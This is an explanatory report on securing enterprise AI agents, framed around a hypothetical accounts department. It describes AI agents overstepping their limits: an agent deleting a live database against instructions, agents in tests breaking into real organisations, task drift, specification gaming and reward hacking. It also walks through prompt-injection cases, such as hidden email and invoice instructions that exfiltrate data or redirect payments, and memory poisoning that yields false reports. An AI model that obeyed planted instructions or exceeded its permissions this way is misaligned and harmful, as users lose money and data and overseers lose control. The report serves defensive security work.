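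The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and send them to an outside web address. The agent ran on the provider's servers, so the victim's company might never have seen the outgoing request in its own monitoring. OpenAI fixed the problem in August 2025, and the paper reports no known victims in this case either. Both cases show that outsiders could make a commercial assistant act against its user, but they don't show how often criminals do so.

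### How often injection succeeds against 2026 models

Testers measure resistance to injection by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the largest public test with a detailed count, a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios involving tools, coding and computer use. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack.

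Newer results come mainly from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, and from model developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws its attacks from public competitions and keeps the test items private so developers cannot train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report some of the tracker's results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's published figures, including one from a Gray Swan test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers OpenAI's own tests, and VentureBeat examines Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8.

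| Model | Test | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker, within 15 attacks | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker, within 15 attacks | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan tracker | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
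| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, average | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, single attempts by an adaptive attacker | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |

In this test, an agent running on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is about 40 times more likely to obey a planted instruction than one running on Gemini 4 Argon. Progress has been quick. In Gray Swan's 15-attempt test, the attack success rate for Anthropic's Opus models fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

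Failure rates from different tests are hard to compare. Opus 4.8 did worse against single attempts in the coding test than against 15 attempts in the general one, probably because the coding attacker adapted its text to the model. Failure rates also depend on how the attack arrives. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks through the chat window, a far lower rate than when the instructions came in content an agent was processing, as in Dana's invoice.

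Dana's agents may also work in a harder setting than most. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as enterprise agents in 147 scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Cohen and Segal work for Alice, a company that sells AI safety services and has an interest in alarming results. Even so, the gap between a failure rate above 50% and one near 2% is a reason for a company to test its own system instead of relying on a published figure.

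A low success rate offers limited protection when an attacker can try again. If each poisoned invoice had a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and attackers can learn from earlier ones. NIST, the US standards institute, found in an analysis of competition data that attacks that worked on robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones too.

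The 0% result for browser agents is impressive, but it should be interpreted with similar care. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero failures in 129 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Attackers also look for whatever the testers missed rather than choosing at random.

### Four properties of an authorized action

A success rate counts how often the agent obeyed text it should not have, so someone must first decide which text that is. This is hard because an agent that ignored all instructions in outside content would be of little use. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows an online recipe. A stranger wrote the instruction to bake at 350°F, and the user wants the agent to obey it.

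They propose that an action is secure only if it has four properties. These depend on the context in which the agent acts, including what the user asked for, what the agent has already done and which sources have authenticated themselves. Applied to the finance agent's change of bank account, the properties work as follows:

- Task alignment means that the agent's steps so far serve the user's objective. The agents have read invoices and looked up a supplier, which is what Dana asked for, so this property holds.
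- Action alignment means that the next action serves the objective. The result is uncertain here. Dana asked only for payments, but a payment needs correct bank details, and a careful employee might well update them.
- Source authorization means that the instructions behind the action came from an authenticated source. The author of the hidden text never logged in, so this property fails.
- Data isolation means that information flows only where the permissions allow. If the company has a rule that text from an invoice must never reach the bank account field, the edit violates it. Most companies have probably never written such a rule.

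Task alignment and action alignment both require judging what Dana meant, which no access-control system does. Such a system checks the identity, action and resource against a rule, and all of these are the same whether or not Dana wanted the new account. Siu and colleagues suggest that another language model could approximate this judgement, but they concede that it may be unreliable when an attacker is trying to fool it.

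Source authorization requires knowing which sentence in the context caused the model to act, though not what Dana intended. Siu and colleagues call identifying that sentence an open problem, and current techniques give only rough answers. Data isolation is closest to classical security because software can check data flows against a table of permitted ones, provided the record of where the data came from is kept when the reader agent summarizes it.

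Siu and colleagues combine the properties in a formula that has a flaw. Let T, A, S and D stand for task alignment, action alignment, authenticated sources and data isolation. Their condition for a secure action is then:

T and A and (S or A) and D

The "or A" is there for cases like the recipe, where a stranger's instruction serves the user's purpose. But the formula already requires A, so the bracketed part is always true when the rest holds. The condition therefore reduces to T and A and D, and source authorization has no effect on the result.

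Siu and colleagues' example of why source authorization is necessary closely resembles Dana's invoice. A user asks an agent to order ingredients, and the recipe website contains an instruction to use a particular payment method. They say that both kinds of alignment hold but that the action is still a violation, because only the user may choose the payment method. Yet their formula would classify the action as secure. It would also permit the change of bank account whenever a judge decided that the edit helped to pay the invoice.

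The verdict in their example is more sensible than the formula. Dana wants the invoice to determine the payment amount, but not the account that receives it. Someone could write this down in advance as a rule about which details may come from outside content. A person would then judge intent once, without pressure, and ordinary software could apply the rule to every invoice. Later sections discuss such designs.

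Leaving the judgement to an automatic detector can make an agent less useful. Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents, in which an injection detector cut successful attacks by 86% but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. A company whose invoice system stopped that often would probably switch the detector off.

### Overstepping without an attacker

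Agents can also exceed their authority when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Suppose a payment to one of Dana's suppliers fails because the supplier has closed its account. The finance agent searches old emails, finds a different account number, edits the supplier's record and pays. The number might belong to another company with a similar name. As with the poisoned invoice, the agent has valid permission for every step, but here there is no malicious text to find.

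Siu and colleagues call it task drift when an agent expands its own objective. In their example, an agent that is supposed to order ingredients also buys a pan because the recipe recommends a certain brand. Source authorization doesn't explain this failure, because no outsider told the agent to buy anything. Only the two alignment properties cover it, and they are the two that require a judgement about intent.

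Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other security agencies describes a related failure, specification gaming, in which an agent meets its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. The agent has permission to change the update settings, and the server's measured uptime would be high.

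Such behaviour varies as much between models as obedience to injected text does. Gray Swan also measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. iAfrica reports that, averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These scenarios invite cheating, so the rates don't predict how often an accounts agent would misbehave. Still, they show that a company can't assume overstepping is rare or happens only when an attacker causes it.

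In the best-known enterprise accident, in July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a customer's live database although the customer had told it to make no changes. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents in security tests had broken into real organisations that the tests were never meant to reach.

The Replit accident is closer to Dana's situation. The agent was technically able to delete the database, and the instruction against changes was only text that the model could fail to follow. A read-only credential would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did. The agents in the laboratories' tests went further and got past other organisations' defences, so ordinary controls at the boundary of the test, such as blocked network access, matter there too.

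### Is the agent an insider threat?

The agencies warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an "insider threat", because it has legitimate access and may appear to function normally. The comparison helps a company plan its defences. A login page can't stop a dishonest bookkeeper, so companies have long limited how much one person can pay, required a second signature and looked for unusual transactions. These measures would restrict the finance agent too.

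Other parts of an insider-threat programme don't transfer to agents. Employers check references, watch for signs of financial trouble or resentment, and rely on the fear of dismissal and prosecution. That fear doesn't deter an agent, and its past behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do with an invoice that contains a new instruction. A dishonest bookkeeper also usually acts alone, whereas a text that manipulates one agent may manipulate every other agent that runs the same model.

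The label can also mislead an investigation. In an injection attack, the attacker is an outsider, and the company needs to find the document that carried the instruction. If it focuses on the finance agent and replaces its credentials, the invoice with the instruction will still be in the mailbox, and the agent will read it again with a new, valid token.

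## Whose identity does an agent act under?

When the finance agent orders a payment, the payment service receives the order and a credential. It has no access to Dana's request, the invoice or the messages between the agents, so which orders it can refuse depends largely on whom the credential identifies. A company can assign the agent's credential in four ways.

| The finance agent uses | What the payment service can tell | What it can refuse |
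|---|---|---|
| Dana's own session | Dana is logged in | Whatever Dana may not do herself |
| A shared service account | Some program in the accounts department is calling | Whatever that account may not do, for every program that uses it |
| Its own identity | The finance agent is calling | Whatever this agent may not do |
| Its own identity plus a delegation from Dana | The finance agent is calling on Dana's behalf | Whatever Dana may not do, the agent may not do, or the delegation leaves out |

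Using Dana's session takes the least work because the agent needs no account of its own. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about identity practices for agents, says people commonly give agents their personal and company credentials. Identity engineers call the result impersonation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, explains that an impersonating program has the person's rights and is indistinguishable from that person. If Dana may pay up to $50,000 and her company wants to limit agents to $1,000, the payment service can't apply the lower limit because the agent's requests look the same as hers.

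Some agents impersonate their users by design. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that agents bypass the permission checks built for programs when they click through websites as a person would.

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. If both of Dana's agents share one, the payment service can't distinguish the finance agent from the reader agent, which opens emails from strangers. The service has to accept payments from both or neither. If the account's key leaks, the company must replace it in every program that uses it.

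Giving the finance agent its own identity solves these problems, but it can also let employees do things they aren't authorized to do. Suppose a colleague of Dana's is allowed to view invoices but not pay them, and asks the orchestrator to pay one. The finance agent is allowed to pay invoices, so the payment service accepts its request. The agent has become a confused deputy for an employee, even though no hidden text was involved. The orchestrator could check the colleague's permissions first, but the payment service couldn't verify that it had.

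With a delegation, the payment service can make that check itself, because the credential identifies both the agent and the person. NIST similarly recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Delegation suits work that somebody requested. If the platform starts a payment run by itself every Monday at 3 a.m., no user is present to delegate anything, so the agent's own identity is more accurate.

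### How an agent gets a token

The tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift were OAuth tokens. In the OAuth standard, an authorization server, usually part of the company's login system, gives a program an access token with limited permissions. These permissions are called scopes, such as "create payments".

MCP uses OAuth between its clients and servers. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence, which would look like this the first time the finance agent calls the MCP server in front of the payment service:

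1. The MCP client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points the client to a document that names the authorization server. It should also list the scopes that the request needs.
2. The client finds the authorization server and identifies itself with a client ID.
3. The client opens Dana's browser at the authorization server. Its request names the MCP server where it will use the token, and includes a value computed from a secret that the client keeps to itself.
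4. Dana logs in and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a one-time code.
5. The client checks, where the response allows it, that the code came from the right authorization server. It then trades the code and its secret for an access token. A thief who intercepted only the code could not make this trade.
6. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server verifies that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server in particular.

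The check in step 6 protects against servers like the currency converter described earlier. Without it, the converter's operator could take the token the finance agent presents there and use it at the payment service. For the same reason, the protocol forbids MCP servers from accepting tokens meant for other services or passing them on.

These checks don't identify a thief, because ordinary access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The Model Context Protocol documentation warns that requests made with stolen tokens appear legitimate. The thieves in the Salesloft Drift breach relied on this. NIST recommends short-lived tokens and Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the caller to prove that it holds a private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

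Authorization is optional in MCP. Servers that run as a local process on the user's machine don't use this sequence and take their credentials from the machine's settings instead. An agent's permissions can also grow during a task. If a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the server refuses it and lists the missing scopes, and the client should then request a new token with its earlier scopes plus the missing ones. An agent can therefore start with few permissions, but after a week of work it may hold every permission that any step required.

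The protocol has become stricter about client IDs. Earlier versions relied on automatic registration, which any client could use. The OpenID Foundation criticised this in 2025 because it created large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer. The July 2026 revision keeps automatic registration only for compatibility with older systems. The preferred IDs are now web addresses where the client's maker publishes a description that the authorization server can fetch and check.

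MCP's authorization rules cover the connection between client and server, but a larger gap remains where the server logs in to the payment service. The OpenID Foundation found that MCP had not fully standardized this step and that many developers built their own solutions. The finance agent could send the MCP server a carefully limited token that records Dana's delegation, and the server could still call the payment service through one account for the whole company. The company would then be back to a shared service account, even if it thought it had chosen a different arrangement.

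### Carrying Dana's authority through the orchestrator

Dana delegates to the orchestrator, which delegates to the finance agent. If the orchestrator simply handed over its own token, the payment service would never learn that the finance agent was involved. Token exchange, which Jones specifies, lets a program trade one token for another that describes the new situation:

1. Dana logs in, and the orchestrator receives a token that identifies her.
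2. The orchestrator sends this token to the authorization server together with a token that identifies the orchestrator itself. The server checks both and issues a new token with Dana as the subject and the orchestrator as the actor.
3. The finance agent receives the new token along with its task. It makes the same kind of exchange with its own identity, and requests a token for use at the payment service.
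4. The authorization server issues a token with the finance agent as the current actor and the orchestrator as an earlier one.

A simplified version of the final token looks like this:

```json
{
  "issuer": "company-login",
  "audience": "payment-service",
  "subject": "dana",
  "scope": "read-invoices create-payments",
  "expires": "10:15",
  "act": {
    "subject": "finance-agent",
    "act": {
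      "subject": "orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

In a real token, the field names are shorter, the expiry time is a number, and the authorization server usually adds a digital signature so that nobody can alter the contents undetected. The "act" field identifies the current actor, and each earlier actor is nested one level deeper, so the token preserves the order in which the task was passed on.

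Jones lets the payment service base its decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor, and calls earlier actors "informational only". The service can therefore refuse because Dana has lost her payment rights, because the scope doesn't include editing supplier records, or because the finance agent isn't allowed to act for her. But a service that follows the standard may not reject a token for having passed through the orchestrator, even if the company's security team discovers at ten o'clock that someone has taken over the orchestrator.

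The authorization server is in a better position because it can refuse the exchange in step 3, when the token the finance agent submits still lists the orchestrator as the current actor. The "may_act" field can also specify who is allowed to act for Dana. Each handover therefore gets one check, at the time of the exchange, and the payment service has to trust that the authorization server made that check.

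A company that adopts token exchange can still end up with less than this. The authorization server decides whether to issue a token with two identities, and if a program submits Dana's token without one of its own, the result is impersonation. Scopes also apply to every service the token is requested for, so a token for both the supplier database and the mailbox, with permission to read and edit, allows reading and editing in both. The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling Dana's original token doesn't automatically cancel the finance agent's.

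Each handover of a task should narrow the permitted actions, a rule that Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) formulate in *AI Identity*. Token exchange makes narrowing possible, but the authorization server's policy has to require it. The OpenID Foundation compares this central method with token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, whose holder can add restrictions and pass the token on without contacting the issuer. These formats avoid the delay of an exchange, but if Dana withdraws her permission, there is no clear way to cancel copies that agents have already passed on.

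Since a company can't count on cancelling every token in time, the OpenID Foundation suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows. If twelve invoices are due this week, the finance agent could get a token for twelve payments. Someone who stole it could make at most twelve payments, even if nobody noticed the theft.

Engineers are trying to make the whole delegation chain usable. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) say the existing standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a delegation path over several exchanges. They propose six formats that differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent delegation in different kinds of token and to mark each actor's type. Without that mark,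 the payment service can't reliably tell from the token whether "finance-agent" is a language-model agent or an ordinary script. Both proposals are individual drafts, not adopted standards.

### Proving which program is calling

Token exchange only helps if the finance agent can prove its identity. The easiest method is an API key, a fixed string that the developer stores in a configuration file. NIST objects that such a key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who copies it can use it. NIST adds that people often leave keys unprotected in files and logs.

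SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) avoids stored keys, so copying the finance agent's configuration file doesn't give a thief a key. It is a standard for identifying workloads, which are running programs, and SPIRE is the software that implements it. When the finance agent's process starts, SPIRE checks properties of the process and its surroundings, such as the machine it runs on. If they match what an administrator registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived identity document and renews it automatically. The finance agent can then prove its identity to the authorization server or other services, and they can prove theirs in return.

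This works well for Dana's two agents because her company controls the machines they run on. The OpenID Foundation considers it a poor fit for agents that deal with other organisations, since a supplier cannot inspect the company's machines and would have to trust the result.

SPIFFE also identifies less than the name "finance agent" suggests. Otsuka and colleagues separate four things that people call an agent's identity:

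- The model is the trained network, which many agents may share.
- The agent is the configuration: the developer's instructions, the tools and the credentials.
- The workload is one running process on one machine.
- The delegated identity is the authority that Dana granted.

When Dana's company approved the finance agent, it approved a configuration and probably a model. SPIFFE, however, verifies the workload, which Otsuka and colleagues describe as authenticating "the container and not the content".

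### What a verified identity leaves open

Suppose the company sets up identity and delegation correctly. SPIFFE identifies the process, and the token names Dana, the orchestrator and the finance agent. The MCP server passes the delegation through to the supplier database, and the scope includes supplier edits. When the poisoned invoice leads the finance agent to request the bank account change, everything in its token is accurate, but the token doesn't record that a stranger's text caused the request.

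Tobin South, lead author of the OpenID Foundation's paper, traces this gap to how people instruct agents. In ordinary software, users show their intent clearly by clicking a button or completing a form, and an auditor can check that later. An agent may instead get a scanned invoice and a voice message, and has to infer what the user has authorized. A signed copy of Dana's request would prove that she asked for the invoices to be settled, but the database would still have no way to check whether that included changing an account number.

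Identity is also hard to assign when an agent starts copies of itself. The finance agent might start five sub-agents to process forty invoices. If they all use the finance agent's token, the payment service treats them as one principal and can't cut off one that misbehaves without cutting off the rest. If each has its own identity, a daily limit of $10,000 per agent lets the five spend $50,000 unless the payment service also limits their combined spending.

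Companies often run many copies of an ordinary program under one identity, and this seldom causes trouble because the copies run the same code. But sub-agents can have different instructions, tools and context, even if they share a model. SPIFFE can tell their processes apart, but the company has to decide whether they count as the same principal. Otsuka and colleagues add that nobody can guarantee an agent is the only copy of itself unless its identity is tied to particular hardware.

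An agent can also change while its identifiers stay the same. Suppose the company approved the finance agent in March. By October, a developer has rewritten its instructions, the model's maker has released a new version, and the shared memory has gained 300 entries. The agent's client ID and SPIFFE identity may still be the same as in March.

Some of these changes are easy to detect. The OpenID Foundation describes identity tokens that include the model, its provider and its version, and a platform can compare a digital fingerprint of the instructions with the approved one. An authorization server could refuse a token if the model or the instructions have changed, much as a host can refuse a tool whose description has changed. But the agent's memory is supposed to change every week. If the company required a new approval for each entry, the agent would save Dana little or no work compared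 with looking up the supplier details herself.

People change too, but Dana keeps the same identity after she learns a new procedure, and her employer can rely on it because she remains responsible for what she does. An agent has no legal standing, so its identity is useful for accountability only if it can be traced to a person or organisation that does. A token that records delegation provides this link, but it identifies who granted the authority, not who caused its misuse.

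Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity systems for agents must start from first principles, because extending those made for people produces systematic failures. NIST instead expects solutions to build on established identity practices. Some of the evidence in *AI Identity* fits NIST's position better. *AI Identity* rates SPIFFE as ready for use and finds that OAuth handles a single delegation well but longer chains poorly. Both findings are reasons to extend the existing standards. The paper's strongest example of a gap, verifying the intent behind an action, is not an identity problem, because a completely new identity system could identify the finance agent perfectly and still approve the change of bank account.

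### Current practice and the NCCoE project

Many companies appear not to have adopted even the existing standards yet. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. They do not give the survey's sample or sponsor, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. They also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in enterprises, which outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1. That ratio covers all non-human identities, not only agents, and mainly shows how many credentials companies already had to manage.

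The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products to show how standards work in practice, supports the general picture. In February 2026 it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a possible project on agents. The candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE, MCP and SCIM, which automates creating and deleting accounts across many systems. The project would initially cover agents inside an enterprise, such as Dana's two, and exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, such as one that a supplier sent to negotiate a late payment.

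Much of the paper consists of questions to the public. They include:

- Which details are essential to an agent's identity, and should they be fixed or change with the task?
- What counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how should companies issue, update and revoke its keys?
- How can a company establish least privilege when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do?
- If an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive is the result, and may the user see it?
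- How can an agent prove its authority for a specific action, or convey the intent behind it?
- How can a company link an agent's actions to a human authorization so that nobody can later deny them?
- Which controls prevent prompt injection, and which limit the harm afterwards?

Existing standards partly address some of these questions. Token exchange can express that the finance agent acts for Dana, and SPIFFE provides strong authentication within one company. Neither conveys intent or helps predict which permissions the finance agent will need.

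The comment period ended on 2 April 2026. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk for November. NIST's post draws on these responses to describe five practices that weaken security: sharing credentials with agents, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under a user's local account, and relying too much on human approval. NIST warns that people who get constant approval requests start to click "allow" without reading them. It compares this to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one. All five practices are old identity management problems that agents make worse through their speed and number.

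NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces that a summary of the comments has been published and lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper had "AI". NCCoE reviews feedback on a rolling basis and plans to use it to draft a project description. It eventually aims to produce a practice guide based on systems built in its own laboratories. Until the guide exists, a company has to combine OAuth, token exchange and SPIFFE itself and decide without NCCoE's help how much the finance agent should be allowed to do.

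## Why does least privilege not bound what an agent can do?

Least privilege, the usual way to limit what the finance agent may do, grants only the permissions its job needs. But an agent's needs depend on the task, and nobody knows all of them before the task begins. Permissions that a reviewer would approve one by one can also cause harm when an agent uses them in sequence.

### Needs that change from week to week

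Suppose Dana's company is considering four permissions for the finance agent. Which ones the agent needs depends on what arrives in the mail.

| This week's invoices | Read supplier records | Create payments | Change bank accounts | Email suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All routine | Needed | Needed | | |
| One supplier has changed banks | Needed | Needed | Needed | |
| One invoice has the wrong total | Needed | Needed | | Needed |

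A role with only the first two permissions is enough for a routine week, but when a supplier changes banks, the agent either stops or tries to pay into a closed account. A role that works in all three weeks needs all four permissions. In a routine week, two of those are unnecessary, including the one that the hidden text in the invoice needs. A fixed role that never blocks legitimate work must include every permission that any of the agent's tasks could require, so it grows as the tasks become more varied.

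The role also gives the agent access to more records than it needs. If the company has 400 suppliers and one of them changes banks each month, the agent needs to edit one record a month but can edit all 400 on any day. Dana may have the same excess access, but on an ordinary day she has no reason to use it, whereas one sentence in an invoice may be enough to make the agent use it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) cautions companies that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions the company has authorized there.

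Some surplus is simply careless, and least privilege removes it. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces damaging actions by language-model systems to three causes:

- Excessive functionality: a tool for reading documents can also delete them.
- Excessive permissions: a tool that only reads a database logs in with an account that can change it.
- Excessive autonomy: the system takes high-impact actions without an independent check.

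OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email. A malicious message tricks it into forwarding sensitive mail to an attacker. A tool that can only read mail would prevent this, as would a read-only login or a rule that the user must press "send".

These fixes suit the reader agent because its job hardly varies and it never needs to send or delete mail. OWASP also advises developers to replace open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command, with narrow ones. The company could replace the reader agent's script with a tool that only extracts text from PDFs. The finance agent benefits less because its job varies. The next section covers systems that grant permissions for a single task.

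### Evidence of over-permissioned agents

Identra's *What is excessive agency?* quotes a 2025 Dimensional Research survey from the identity company SailPoint's research on agents. 39% of organisations reported that agents had accessed unauthorised systems, and 80% of companies said their agents had taken unintended actions. Identra doesn't give the sample size or say who answered. The percentages also count organisations, so a company with one incident among a thousand agents counts the same as one where every agent overstepped. A survey of incidents also wouldn't detect permissions that an agent holds but never uses.

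The share of security advisories that Shifat and colleagues classified as excessive agency comes from a known sample, but it describes flaws in published software, not the roles that companies give their agents. Measuring those roles directly would require comparing the permissions each agent holds with the ones it uses over several months.

### Harmless permissions in a harmful order

Suppose Dana's two agents have ten tools between them. They can search the mailbox, open an attachment, extract its text, read the shared memory, write to it, look up a supplier, edit a supplier's record, create a payment, check a payment's status and send an email. A reviewer has ten permissions to consider, but the agents can combine these tools into 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 sequences of three different tools. At five minutes each, reviewing the permissions takes 50 minutes and reviewing the sequences takes 60 hours.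 With twenty tools there would be 6,840 sequences, and real tasks often take more than three steps.

One of the 720 sequences is "open an attachment, edit a supplier's record, create a payment". The reviewer approves all three permissions because invoices come as attachments, suppliers change banks, and the system exists to make payments. When the attachment is the poisoned invoice, this sequence sends the company's money to the attacker. The order matters because a payment created before the edit would still reach the real supplier.

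Reviewing every sequence wouldn't solve the problem even if the company could do it. The same three steps in the same order are correct when the supplier has changed banks and sends a genuine notice. The legitimate and fraudulent cases differ in where the new account number came from, which a list of tool names doesn't show.

Companies have long used separation of duties to prevent dangerous combinations of permissions. An auditor would object to a clerk who could both change a supplier's bank account and pay into it. Ten tools make only 45 pairs, so a reviewer can check them all, and should remove one of these two permissions from the finance agent. As with the existing split between the two agents, this helps only if whoever changes the account details verifies the new account independently.

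John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, gives a different example in *Agentic Security* (2026). A tool accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's text leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them. The agent then emails the summary and the affected data to someone outside. The agent had permission to delete records and send email, and Sotiropoulos describes such sequences as remaining "in policy".

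### The lethal trifecta

Since nobody can review every sequence, some practitioners look for a few properties that make a whole group of sequences dangerous. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three in June of that year. An agent is open to data theft if it has all of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
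- a way to communicate externally that could carry stolen data out

Access to private data gives an attacker something worth taking, exposure to untrusted content lets the attacker give the agent instructions, and the ability to communicate externally lets the attacker receive the data. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three together.

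GitHub's official MCP server had all three parts of the trifecta by itself. An agent using it could read public issues (bug reports and requests that anyone can file), open private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes), which could expose the private data. Vendors that learn of such a flaw usually block the route the data took out. But MCP encourages users to combine tools from different makers, so Dana's company could assemble the trifecta from three tools that are each safe on their own, and no vendor could fix it.

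Willison distrusts products that claim to detect injected instructions, because stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025), published a few months later, discusses some evidence for this from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Models released in 2026 resist injection much better, but removing the tool that sends data out works however the attacker words the instructions.

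The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledges. Suppose Dana's company removes the email tool and every other way for the agents to send information out. Its supplier data is then safe from this kind of theft, but the hidden text can still cause the finance agent to change a bank account and pay into it.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published at the end of October, covers this case too. It applies until research provides a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. Until then, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

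- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes editing a supplier's record or creating a payment. A new session starts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session is not allowed to operate autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

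Meta adapted the idea from a rule for developers of Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* concerns code that combines untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Chromium's developers can often comply by writing the code in a safer language, which costs users nothing. Agent developers don't have such an easy choice, because all three of Meta's properties are things that users want. Dana's system has all of them, and the company would have to give one up:

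| Properties kept | How the system would work | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | The agents read only content from senders the company trusts | Dana handles all other invoices herself, and a criminal who takes over a trusted supplier's mailbox still gets through |
| A and C | The agents work in a test environment with no real money or records | The agents can't pay anyone |
| A and B | The agents prepare payments and edits, and Dana approves each one | Dana has to check every item |

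The company can't comply just by assessing each agent separately. The reader agent handles untrusted invoices, and the finance agent has the sensitive access and makes the changes, so neither appears to have all three properties. But the reader agent's summary carries the stranger's text into the finance agent's context. Meta tells developers to focus on breaking the path from A through B to C, and by that standard the summary is an untrustworthy input to the finance agent.

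An agent may also switch properties during a session if the switch breaks that path. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access but no access to internal systems. It then gains access to those systems and permanently loses the ability to communicate externally.

The rule makes reviews much shorter. For ten tools, a reviewer answers 30 questions, three per tool, instead of checking 720 sequences. Meta suggests that MCP tools could declare which of the properties they have, so that software could allow a call, refuse it or ask for approval according to the developer's policy.

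Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's original diagram, which labeled every combination of two properties "safe". He argued that combining untrustworthy inputs with the ability to change state can cause harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, not only private data. On that reading, an agent without B can still change state and communicate, but it has no access to systems that matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

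Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on someone correctly deciding which systems are sensitive. They could easily mistake the shared memory of supplier details for a harmless notepad. The reader agent could then process an invoice and write a false account number to that memory while having only A and C. If the company also treated its own memory as a trusted source, the finance agent could read the number in a new session the following week and make the payment with only B and C. The attacker would get the money even though both sessions appeared to follow the rule.

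An attack can succeed even when the classification is correct. Suppose the agents can read invoices and supplier records but can't change or send anything. The reader agent tells Dana that the supplier has a new account, and she enters it herself. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence outcomes" that the rule doesn't cover, but for an accounts department the loss could be as large as if the agent had made the payment. Sotiropoulos describes a similar case in which someone plants a false entry in an assistant's memory, and the assistant then reports that a supplier payment has passed its policy checks. A finance employee trusts the report and approves a fraudulent payment.

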